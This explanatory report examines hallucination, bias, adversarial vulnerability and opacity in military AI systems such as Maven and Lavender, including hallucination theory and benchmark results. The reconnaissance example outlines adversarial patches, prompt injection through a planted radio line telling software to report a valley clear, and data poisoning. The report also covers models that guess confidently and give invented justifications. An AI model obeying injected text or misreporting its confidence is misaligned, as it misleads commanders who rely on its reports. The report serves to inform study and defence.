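# Hallucination, opacity, bias and adversarial vulnerability as limits of AI in military use

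## Where armed forces use AI models and what counts as a limit

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) models to find objects in aerial images, to rank targets and plans, and to read and write text. Developers fit these models to large collections of examples instead of writing out the rules they follow. The models are fast and work at a scale no staff of analysts could match, but they fail differently from both older software and people. Four failures recur in the debate over military use: models present falsehoods as fact (hallucination), they err in a consistent direction because of skewed data (bias), opponents can deliberately deceive them (adversarial vulnerability), and it is hard to find out why a model produced a given output (opacity).

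How much each failure matters depends on the system. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that a criticism of one kind of military AI often does not apply to another. Ethnic bias based on appearance is a concern for a face-recognition tool, but hardly for a program that summarises intercepted radio traffic, which is more likely to handle a dialect badly.

### Three uses

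The best-known system for finding objects in imagery is Maven, which the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) began in 2017. Analysts then often spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies, according to *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), testimony to Congress by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Maven's engineers built classifiers, which are models that assign an input, such as part of an image, to a category, to do the first pass. The results now appear in the Maven Smart System, a map-based platform from the software company Palantir. Yellow boxes mark potential targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces or no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Human analysts remain responsible for checking the labels, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does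 It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

Maven now handles much more than drone video. By 2024 the US command for the Middle East was feeding it data from 179 sources, and it now includes language models. The first was Anthropic's Claude, before Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over terms of use. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, and that officials credit Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran. These are the Pentagon's own figures, and they don't include the share of wrong identifications.

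A decision-support system is software that analyses information or recommends actions for a human decision-maker. Armed forces have used such systems since the 1970s, beginning with decision trees that specialists built by hand. The Israeli military's Lavender is a recent and much-disputed example. According to Wood and colleagues, Lavender combines patterns of phone calls and messages, social-media connections and frequent changes of residence into a risk score for each person, then ranks people by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat. Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. A companion system, Gospel, locates and evaluates buildings, tunnels and other structures as possible targets. Israel has likened Gospel to a glorified spreadsheet and says that a human operator must approve every strike.

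Other decision-support systems rank ways to attack a target or conduct an operation. A tool in Maven proposes an aircraft and munition for each target. Thunderforge, a project of the company Scale AI and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, was meant to draft operations plans and compare courses of action through automated wargames, according to a DefenseScoop (2025) report from when the contract was new.

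GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for general chat tools, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it on 31 August 2026, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*, reports that about 3 million military and civilian staff have access. Stanley estimated that perhaps 80,000 people in the whole department used AI before the portal opened, and testified in May that the portal had 1.2 million users. The latest figure, from September, is roughly 2 million users a week. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reports that the number exceeded 2 million, while MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* gives it as "up to 2 million people a week".

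Much of this work is clerical. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that early users praised the portal for memos, slides and award packages. But clerical work is hard to separate from operational work. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that an Army team that builds tools on GenAI.mil, Maven and other platforms cut the time to file a spot report, a short notice of something just observed, from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. An error in a spot report can do more harm than one in a slide deck because it can travel up the chain of command and influence a decision.

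### Training, confidence and calibration

A model is a long calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train a classifier, developers collect images in which people have marked and named the objects. They run an image through the calculation, measure how far the output is from the human label, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this many times over the whole collection. Maven's vision models learned this way from millions of labelled images. No one tells the model what a tank is, so it learns whatever patterns in the pixels go with the label "tank". These may include the shape of the turret, the colour of the ground in the training pictures, or both.

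A classifier usually gives a confidence score with its output. In a common design, it calculates one raw number per category, and a formula called softmax converts these into scores that add up to one. The formula raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each raw number and divides each result by the total. Suppose the raw numbers are 4 for tank, 2 for lorry and 1 for car. The scores are then 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, and the screen shows "tank, 84%". An operator can set a threshold, say 80%, below which the software shows no box. Lowering the threshold reduces the number of missed vehicles but increases false alarms.

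The score only measures how well an object fits each category relative to the others on the list. If the list contains only tank, lorry and car, a combine harvester's score is still divided among those three, and one of them may come out high.

Whether to believe the 84% depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model gives a thousand objects a score of 0.9 and about 900 of the labels are correct, it is well calibrated at that level; if 700 are correct, it is overconfident. Calibration depends on the setting as well as the model. For example, a classifier might catch 95 of every 100 rocket launchers and mistake 2 of every 100 lorries for launchers. On a test set of 500 launchers and 500 lorries, it raises 485 alarms, of which 475, or 98%, are right. In a region with 10 launchers and 990 lorries, the same classifier raises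 about 29 alarms, and only about a third are right because launchers are much rarer there. An operator who still treats each alarm as 98% certain will be wrong about two times in three.

A language model learns by the same kind of adjustment, but from text. In the first stage of training, it learns to predict the next word or fragment of a word. The text itself contains the answer, so nobody has to label it. Developers can therefore train on enormous quantities of web pages, books and computer code, whereas a military classifier depends on a narrower set of images. Further training then rewards answers that follow instructions and solve problems. A vision-language model also takes images as input.

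For a military user, classifiers and language models differ mainly in their output. A classifier picks a label from a fixed list and gives it a score, whereas a language model writes sentences word by word, with no list of permitted answers and usually no score for each claim. The language model does compute a probability for every possible next word, but a probable word can still be part of a false sentence. Most chat tools also pick each word partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same question can get different answers. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) reports that Microsoft's Copilot, when asked which military documents it could usefully summarise, gave a different list when the conversation was repeated on another day. The model behind that tool, GPT-4 Turbo, is several generations old. Random selection is still common,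 though developers can reduce it.

### Four failures in one reconnaissance task

In a hypothetical example, a brigade must send a supply convoy through a wooded valley and wants to know whether enemy rocket launchers have moved in. A drone films the valley and a classifier marks the vehicles. A language model reads the week's patrol reports and intercepted messages, then writes a one-page summary with a recommendation.

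A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. Here the summary states that a patrol saw four launchers at the northern end on Tuesday, when no patrol went there that day. The sentence has the same tone and format as the true ones around it, so an officer can catch the error only by checking the reports, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

Bias is a systematic, rather than random, skew in a model's errors or advice. The developers took most of their training pictures in summer on open ground, but the valley is under snow. The classifier repeatedly misses launchers beneath white branches and mistakes timber lorries, which were rare in the training pictures, for launchers. Flying the drone a second time does little to help because the classifier repeats these errors, whereas random ones would average out.

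Adversarial vulnerability is a model's weakness to inputs prepared to mislead it. An enemy might fix a printed pattern to the roof of each launcher so that an image classifier labels the launcher a civilian lorry with 97% confidence (an adversarial example). The enemy could mislead a language model by planting a line in a radio message that tells any software reading it to report a valley clear (prompt injection). The enemy might also have added doctored pictures to a public image collection before the developers used it for training (data poisoning).

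Opacity is the difficulty of finding out why a model produced a given output. The commander may ask why a box marked 91% was labeled a launcher. The number came from millions of multiplications, none of which corresponds to a reason such as "tubes on the rear deck". The language model can generate reasons if asked, but its explanation is another output and may not describe the calculation behind the first. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, warns commanders about such invented justifications in its guidance on decision-support systems. Opacity also makes the other three failures harder to catch, because correct and incorrect boxes look the same on the screen.

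### What sets war apart from civilian use

Hospitals and banks also face all four failures, but war makes them worse, first because data is scarcer. A bank has records of millions of past loans and knows which borrowers repaid, while large wars between modern armies are rare and each differs from the last in weapons, terrain and tactics. CSET concludes that combat data may be too limited for a system to predict outcomes in war, and that traditional intelligence methods can be more useful in such cases. Wood and colleagues give an example from South Korea, where the maker of the Cheongeom anti-tank missile advertises an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 image frames. They point out that this amounts to less than ten hours of film. The comparison is a little unfair, since well-chosen stills vary far more than consecutive frames of a film. Still, it shows that a buyer can learn little from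 the number of frames without knowing how many landscapes, seasons and vehicle types they cover.

Civilian AI systems have adversaries such as spammers and fraudsters, but an army faces a state with the money, expertise and strong motives to study its sensors and feed them false signals. Camouflage and decoys, which are far older than computers, also corrupt training data, because a model trained on sensor recordings from the last campaign learns partly from what the enemy chose to show.

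Armed forces buy these systems largely for speed, which leaves less time to check their output. Stanley told Congress that Maven had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Tom's Hardware reports an official's statement that the system can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, and that an Army corps using it matched, with about 20 people, the output of a 2,000-person cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The two figures come from different occasions, but if 20 people had to check 1,000 recommendations in an hour, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one person's time. CSIS holds that the platform speeds up decisions without loss of rigour, but the exercise results it cites cover output and staffing and include no error rate.

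Finally, a strike cannot be undone, whereas a shop can refund a customer and a bank can reopen an account. Irreversible harm also makes it harder to improve the system. Civilian users complain when a system gets something wrong, and developers turn the complaints into new training data. After a strike on the wrong building, no one may ever find out who was inside, and the error may be recorded as a success.

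### Three meanings of "limit"

People who call these failures "limits of AI" can mean at least three things, and the remedy differs for each.

A limit in principle applies to any decision-maker, including people. CSET gives the question "What will the enemy do?" as an example of uncertainty that nobody can eliminate. If the enemy commander has not yet decided whether to move the launchers tonight, no sensor or archive contains the answer. CSET infers that such questions still require human judgment. That may be right, but because people face the same limit, the conclusion needs another reason, such as the need for a person to be accountable for the decision. The limit does justify suspicion of any forecast that is too precise, whether it comes from a model or a person.

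A limit of the method comes from how developers build and train today's models. The brigade's classifier learned from examples and has no separate information about what a launcher is for. If the enemy fields a vehicle of a new design, the classifier will score it against the old categories and may label it a "lorry". An experienced analyst who had also never seen the vehicle could still infer its purpose from the tubes, the scorched ground behind it and the ammunition truck parked alongside. Running the same classifier more carefully would not fix this, but a different kind of model might.

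A limit of practice comes from choices about data, scoring, purchasing or procedure that someone could change now, not from what a model can or cannot learn. The classifier failed in the snow because nobody paid for winter pictures. The Pentagon's oversight of AI is a real example. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that the Pentagon office for responsible AI had filled 3 of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan remained incomplete. The working council on responsible AI had not met from late 2024 until August 2025.

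Two questions are usually enough to classify a failure. The first is whether any decision-maker could have done better with the same information. If not, the limit is one of principle. If so, the second question is whether the users could have prevented the failure with the same kind of model by using better data, different scoring or a stricter procedure. The limit is one of practice if they could have, and one of method if they could not. Many real cases are mixed, and a commander may be unable to tell the limits apart. No camera can see a launcher parked inside a barn, which is a limit of principle. A model may miss a launcher under snow-laden branches because it was trained on too few such pictures, which is a limit of practice. Missing a launcher of an unknown type is a limit of method. In all three cases, the commander sees the same empty patch of map. The classification can also change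 over time, because once researchers find a working remedy for a limit of method, an army that doesn't adopt it has a limit of practice.

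## Why language models state falsehoods

A language model can produce false statements even if every sentence in its training data is true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proved this for the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, revised the theory and added experiments. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI. The papers give two causes: the statistics of the first stage make some errors unavoidable, and the tests that developers use to compare finished models then reward guessing.

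In November 2025, ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek were asked what "PGGB" stands for. None of them declined to answer. Their answers were an invented statistical term, an investment fund and "Perfect Guard Group Buy", but the letters stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain.

### Judging a text and writing one

The proof compares two tasks. One is to write a text. The other is to sort texts that already exist into valid ones and errors, which Kalai and colleagues call the "is-it-valid" problem (IIV). Any model that writes can also sort, because it assigns a probability to every text: a user can label a text valid if the probability is high and an error if it is low. So if a model sorts a certain kind of fact badly, it must also write about that kind of fact badly. The theorem says how badly:

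err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that a text the model writes is an error. V is the set of plausible valid texts, E is the set of plausible errors, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in them. The cut-off for sorting is 1/|E|, the probability each error would have if the model spread its output evenly over the errors. The term err_iiv is the share of texts the model sorts wrongly in a test made up of half valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training source, and half errors, drawn with equal probability from E. The term δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to all texts above the cut-off and the frequency with which those texts occur in the training source.

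The factor of 2 comes from the two ways of sorting a text wrongly. The first is to put a false text above the cut-off. Each such text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the sorting test but more than 1/|E| of what the model writes, which is at least twice as much. The second is to put a valid text below the cut-off. A calibrated model gives the region below the cut-off its proper total probability. Valid texts there can have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest goes to errors.

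An officer's birthday that never appears in the training data is a simple test case. Excluding "I don't know", there are 365 plausible replies, of which 1 is valid and 364 are errors. A model with no information gives each a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, and so classifies all 365 as errors. It classifies the false half of the test correctly and the valid half incorrectly, so err_iiv is one half. No reply has a probability above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the true rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

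In principle, δ can be large. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors but is badly calibrated. The first stage of training tends to keep δ small, however, because it rewards a model for matching the frequencies of its source. If the total probability above the cut-off were too high or too low, simply scaling it would improve the training score, and training continues until such easy improvements run out. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, a model from 2023, are consistent with this. They found that it was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage and less so after later training.

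The theorem assumes error-free training data and a finite set of plausible texts. It doesn't depend on the model's design or on whether the model writes one word at a time. Real training data contain mistakes, and models repeat those too, so actual error rates can be higher than the bound.

### Facts that appear once

The theorem has most force for facts with no pattern behind them. Nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the singleton rate, sr, which is the share of training examples whose question comes up exactly once in the whole collection. With N examples, and with a probability of at least 99%,

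err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question (364 for birthdays) and ln is the natural logarithm. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a model fresh from the first stage should therefore give false dates for at least about 20% of birthdays. The "about" matters for small collections. With a million examples, the square-root term is 0.118 and the guaranteed rate drops to less than 8%. With 100 million examples, the term is 0.015 and the guarantee is 18%.

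The share of facts that a model has seen only once helps predict its errors because of Alan Turing's estimate of the chance that the next item in a sample will be new. If a fifth of the examples in a collection appear only once, roughly a fifth of future questions will be about people who are missing from it, and those are the questions the model gets wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate close to the share of examples that appear only once, so a model need not make errors about facts it has already seen. Models rarely get national capitals or Einstein's birthday wrong, since these facts recur constantly.

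Much of what a headquarters needs to know appears rarely, if at all, in public text. Hundreds of public texts give the range of a common rocket launcher, but the load that a certain bridge can bear since its last repair, or the name of a battalion's new deputy commander, may be in only one document, or in none that a commercial developer could collect. A model that answers from memory will still produce a number of tonnes or a plausible surname, because its training data contains many answers of that form, even if the fact itself appears rarely or never. An army that buys a commercial model can't calculate the singleton rate, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, because it doesn't have that data. It can make a rough guess by estimating how many independent public sources would mention a fact, and for most tactical facts the number is close to zero.

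Language models can also state falsehoods when no facts are missing. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes individual letters hard to count. Kalai and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly. A better model can therefore fix this kind of error, but better reasoning can't recover a bridge's load limit from data that don't contain it.

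### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

Before releasing the product of the first stage, called a base model, as a chat tool, developers train it further on graded answers. This reduces hallucination considerably and could also teach the model to abstain, or decline to answer when it is not sure enough. Kalai and colleagues argue that this training falls short because of how the field scores models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a falsehood, and any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstention. Of ten influential tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstention. The tenth, WildBench, gave a little, but under its instructions "I don't know" could still rank below an answer with factual errors.

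Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2%, got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. o4-mini scored higher on accuracy, the usual headline figure, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When the researchers told both models that errors carried no penalty and that they should always guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, with 21.8% against 20.2%.

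This is good evidence that the usual scoring favours models that guess, but weaker evidence that scoring explains why they guess, because nobody in the study trained the same model under two scoring rules and compared the results. Developers can also score their own training however they like, and OpenAI evidently got GPT-5-mini to decline often, regardless of what public leaderboards rewarded. To the extent that scoring is the cause, developers could reduce the problem by changing their practice, whereas the errors of base models come from the method itself.

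### A score that makes guessing costly

The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, subtract t/(1−t) points for each error, give one point for a correct answer and zero for an abstention, and state all this in the question. At t = 0.9 an error costs 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. If a model's chance of being right is c, answering earns on average

c − 9(1 − c) = 10c − 9

which is positive only if c is above 0.9. A model that is 95% sure gains half a point on average by answering. At 80% it loses one point, and at 50% it loses four. Suppose a staff officer asks ten questions about bridges and the model is 80% sure of each answer. Answering them all yields eight correct answers and two errors, a score of 8 − 18 = −10, so silence would have been better. Under ordinary accuracy scoring the same ten answers earn 8 points and silence earns none.

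Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that the American SAT exam once used. The new idea is to tell the model the penalty, so that it can guess when guessing is harmless and otherwise abstain. Kalai and colleagues tried this in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, four leading models of the time. In nearly every case the models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them.

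Instructing a model to be careful works only as well as the model can judge its own reliability. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

A single penalty for all errors is also a poor fit for military decisions. A false report that a valley is clear may send a convoy into an ambush, while a false report of launchers only sends it on a longer route, but the model would lose nine points for either error. The researchers accept that the seriousness of an error depends on the situation and that their three outcomes (correct, incorrect, abstain) are a simplification. An army could set different penalties for different errors in its own acceptance tests.

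Some evaluators have begun to change their scoring. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the testing firm's main index now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on a test of factual recall and 5% to a low rate of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right. With those weights, a model that gets 60% of the questions right and 10% wrong would gain from another guess only if it were at least about 65% sure. That threshold is well below the 90% in the example, but it would be zero if the index scored accuracy alone.

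### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Several mathematical results appear to rule out a cure. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses an argument from the theory of computation. It sets up a table with every model of the kinds now in use down the side, every possible question along the top, and each model's answer in the cells. It then defines the truth so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 from model 2's, and so on down the diagonal. Every model is therefore wrong on at least one question, and a small change to the construction makes each one wrong on infinitely many. The proof allows unlimited error-free training data and unlimited training time, so more of either would not prevent these errors.

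The result is correct but has less bearing on practice than the title suggests. The proof assumes exactly one correct output per question, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless it is the correct output. It also uses a ground truth constructed so that the models fail. Xu and colleagues show that no training procedure succeeds for every conceivable ground truth, but they don't establish how often a model errs on practical questions, such as those about patrols and bridges. Infinitely many failures can still be a tiny share of the questions people ask. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this argument. The proof also applies to any computer program, and in that respect the result is closer to a limit in principle.

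Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable "only for base models". Their counterexample is a system that answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, but it is of little use to an intelligence officer. Later researchers have used proofs to try to measure how much usefulness a system loses by avoiding falsehoods.

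Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, studies how many questions a system can be guaranteed to answer without error if it may answer yes, no or abstain. In some domains, a program that never errs must abstain on some questions that have a definite answer. For example, in a formal system of arithmetic, such as the usual axioms for whole numbers, some statements follow from the axioms, others contradict them, and some do neither. No program can answer yes to every statement of the first kind and no to every statement of the second, even if it may abstain on all the rest.

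As Imamura points out, this is a worst-case result and does not estimate how often real models hallucinate. It also does not apply to simpler domains, such as arithmetic with addition alone, or to any fixed, finite list of questions, since a program can look up the right answers in a table. For example, asking whether there is a launcher in each of the ten thousand grid squares of a map is a finite list of questions, and the difficulty is getting the facts to fill the table.

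Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, call a model innovative if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. Let K be the largest number of true statements the world can contain and |U| the number of possible statements absent from the training data. They prove that an innovative model hallucinates with a probability of at least 1 − K/|U|. If K is a million and |U| is a billion, that is 99.9%. They also bound the rate of hallucination: with the same numbers, there is a 95% chance that at least 98% of what the model writes beyond its training data is false. An earlier proof by Kalai and Vempala (2024) covered only calibrated models and left open whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. The newer proof shows that it can't unless it also stops producing statements outside its training data.

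The framework depends on the assumption that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This holds for birthdays but not for sums, since a model can learn to add numbers it has never seen together, or for summaries of documents. No sentence about last Tuesday's patrol is in the training data, but if the patrol's report is in the model's input, true sentences about it are more likely than false ones. The framework leaves out such inputs. Das and Srivastava tested it on very simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, and the share of new sentences closely tracked the share that human and machine judges rejected. They leave open whether modern models behave the same way, and suggest that feedback on whether outputs are true may reduce hallucination without suppressing novelty.

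Together, the proofs rule out a model that answers every question from memory and is never wrong. They allow for a model that is rarely wrong but often declines to answer, so the practical question is how often it must decline to reach a given level of reliability.

### Consistency checks and the price of silence

Kalai and colleagues measured this trade-off on SimpleQA with a consistency check. The model answers a question twice, independently, and judges whether the two answers match. The user sees the first answer if they match and "I don't know" otherwise. The check works because invented details tend to vary between attempts. If a model picks a birthday at random, two wrong answers will match about once in 364 tries.

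The table shows the results when no penalty is stated. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from two published scores, one that ignores errors and one that subtracts a point for each error.

| Model | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Share of given answers that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 28% → 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 47% → 25% |
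| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 49% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 45% → 37% |

For the first three models, the check removed about two-thirds of the errors but also lowered the share of questions answered correctly by 7 to 13 percentage points. Coverage fell much further, from 99% of the questions to 70% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 96% to 51% for Grok 4. Even then, at least one in eight of the remaining answers was wrong, which is too many for a threshold of 90%. The method also needs three model calls per question, which matters to an army that bought the system for speed.

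Users may not welcome abstention. Imamura cites experiments by Nirman and colleagues (2024) in which many people preferred falsehoods, stated confidently or without any warning, to an open admission of ignorance. A commander who gets "I don't know" to half the questions may turn to a tool that answers all of them. Buyers therefore have to ask for abstention and test for it, because choosing tools by user satisfaction will not favor it.

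### What current models do

The most closely watched measurements come from *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built for Artificial Analysis. The original had 6,000 questions in six domains, including law, health and engineering, but none was military. The researchers chose questions that are hard for leading models, which answer without search or documents. A new version with 3,000 questions replaced the original in October 2026.

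Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, which include wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. A rate of 50% means that when the model didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer half the time and a partial answer or no answer the other half. It doesn't mean that half of the model's statements are false.

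Leading models differ widely on this measure. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%, both at a high effort setting. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50% that month, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% in November. The Pentagon's chat portal offers models from both Google and OpenAI, so the choice of model there may matter a great deal for questions answered from memory.

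The hallucination rate alone does not show how many questions a model gets right or wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in October, 68%, and a net score (correct minus wrong) of 46. It therefore got about 22% of the questions wrong and left about 10% without a full answer, which makes its hallucination rate about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54, so it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Per hundred questions, Fable gave 9 more correct answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. If each wrong answer lost nine points, Carbon would score above zero and Fable far below, although neither model was told of such a rule.

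A low hallucination rate alone does not prove that a model is knowledgeable, because a useless model that declines to answer nearly every question also scores well. In an earlier snapshot from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

Hallucination rates are falling, though unevenly. In late 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro got 53% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 88%, while Grok 4 had a rate of 64%. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, against 92% for its predecessor. Those figures come from the older question set. The firm has since dropped questions that had become too easy, so GPT-6.2 Astra's higher rate of 59% does not necessarily mean that OpenAI's models got worse. Among Google's models, the rate fell from 88%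 to 4% within a year. The change of questions is unlikely to explain so large a drop, which suggests that developers can train models to abstain when the developers choose to.

### Answering from documents

Military users usually want a model to read reports rather than recite facts from memory. The standard technique for this is retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's input before it answers. Retrieval addresses the cause of error behind the singleton theorem because it supplies facts that appeared once or never in training. Kalai and colleagues accept that retrieval reduces hallucination, but point out that accuracy scoring still rewards guessing when the search does not yield a confident answer.

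Language models handle failed searches poorly and may answer when they should refuse. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights on three sets of questions. The first set pairs each question with a passage that looks relevant but lacks the answer, the second requires facts from several documents, one of which is missing, and the third has questions with no definite answer. The researchers compared each model's preference for the most likely first word of an answer with its preference for the most likely first word of a refusal. This measure matched the models' actual behaviour in 97.6% of cases. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the 9-billion-weight Qwen 3.5 to 41% for the 4-billion-weight Gemma 3.

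The study also traced part of the cause to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5%, that drives the choice between answering and abstaining. The components that promote answering act early in the calculation, while those that promote abstention act later and are often too weak to reverse the result. The model therefore answers even though its internal values contain evidence that the question is unanswerable. A small extra classifier that reads these components raised the share of correct decisions by 12.2 percentage points and cut needless refusals by a factor of 2.5. Nguyen and colleagues found similar gains in models of up to 35 billion weights. To use the method, an army needs access to the model's internal values, which customers of closed commercial models don't normally get.

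A language model given the right document may still misreport what it says. Voronoi reports that AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of the cases evaluated in tests by the European Broadcasting Union. That figure covers many kinds of misrepresentation and doesn't isolate cases in which the assistant had the correct article, so it is only a rough guide to how a model would handle patrol reports.

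Conflicting documents are harder still. Suppose a patrol reports a bridge intact and an intercepted message reports it destroyed. If the model follows each source half the time, two runs will disagree in half of all cases, and a consistency check will flag the conflict in those cases. But if some feature such as an official tone makes the model follow the message 95% of the time, both runs will repeat the message in about 90% of cases, whether or not it is true. Kalai and colleagues supplied no documents in their experiment, so the error reductions in the table can't be carried over to conflicting documents.

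The check fails against deliberate deception for the same reason. If an enemy sends a false radio message about the bridge and the search returns it, every run of the model will probably give the same false answer, and a reader who follows the citation will find a document that supports it. The model has not hallucinated by the definition used here, since it reported its source correctly. An analyst might notice that three reports of the destroyed bridge all came from one radio transmitter and count them as one. A model can do the same only if the documents record where their information came from and the search includes that record in its results.

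## Biased and missing training data in target recognition

A classifier labels a vehicle using only the image and the weights that training produced, and it cannot check its answer against a document. Gaps and mistakes in the training images therefore lead to wrong identifications on the map. The images may lack certain terrain, weather or camera angles, and some may be labeled wrongly. Wrong labels do the most harm when they describe a person's role in a war, which a camera cannot record.

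### Terrain, weather and camera angle

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and the conditions in which people use the model. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with overhead images of Houston, Russia and Germany from research on finding flooded buildings. A model trained on images of Houston would not necessarily do well in the other two places, because the landscapes are so different. The images do not measure how far performance would drop.

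A classifier learns any pattern that goes with a label, so it may depend on the background. If every tank in the training pictures stands on pale sand, the contrast between a dark hull and a bright background predicts the label well, and training never penalises a model for relying on it. In a forest that contrast disappears, and the classifier's score for "tank" falls even though the tank looks the same to a person.

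*Does Military AI Have Gender?* (Chandler, 2021), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes a test by civilian researchers of image classifiers that scored 97% on ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs. Their accuracy fell to 50–55% on ObjectNet, a collection that shows objects on their sides, from odd angles and in cluttered rooms. The classifiers date from 2019 or earlier.

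The US Air Force saw a larger drop after a change of sensor. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, 2021) describes the test, based on a talk by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. An experimental program did well at finding one surface-to-surface missile seen at a slant. When the testers switched to a second sensor, which searched for several missiles from almost directly overhead, the program was right about 25% of the time, while its stated confidence was 90%.

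Simpson gave no sample size. The second data set also changed both the angle and the number of missiles, so it is unclear which caused the drop in accuracy. A more useful finding is that confidence stayed high when accuracy collapsed, so a rule that hides boxes below 80% confidence would probably have hidden few of these errors. Training practice only partly explains the failure. Simpson blamed the training data and not the algorithm, but a person who has seen a missile from the side can usually recognise one from above without thousands of new pictures.

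### Maven's record

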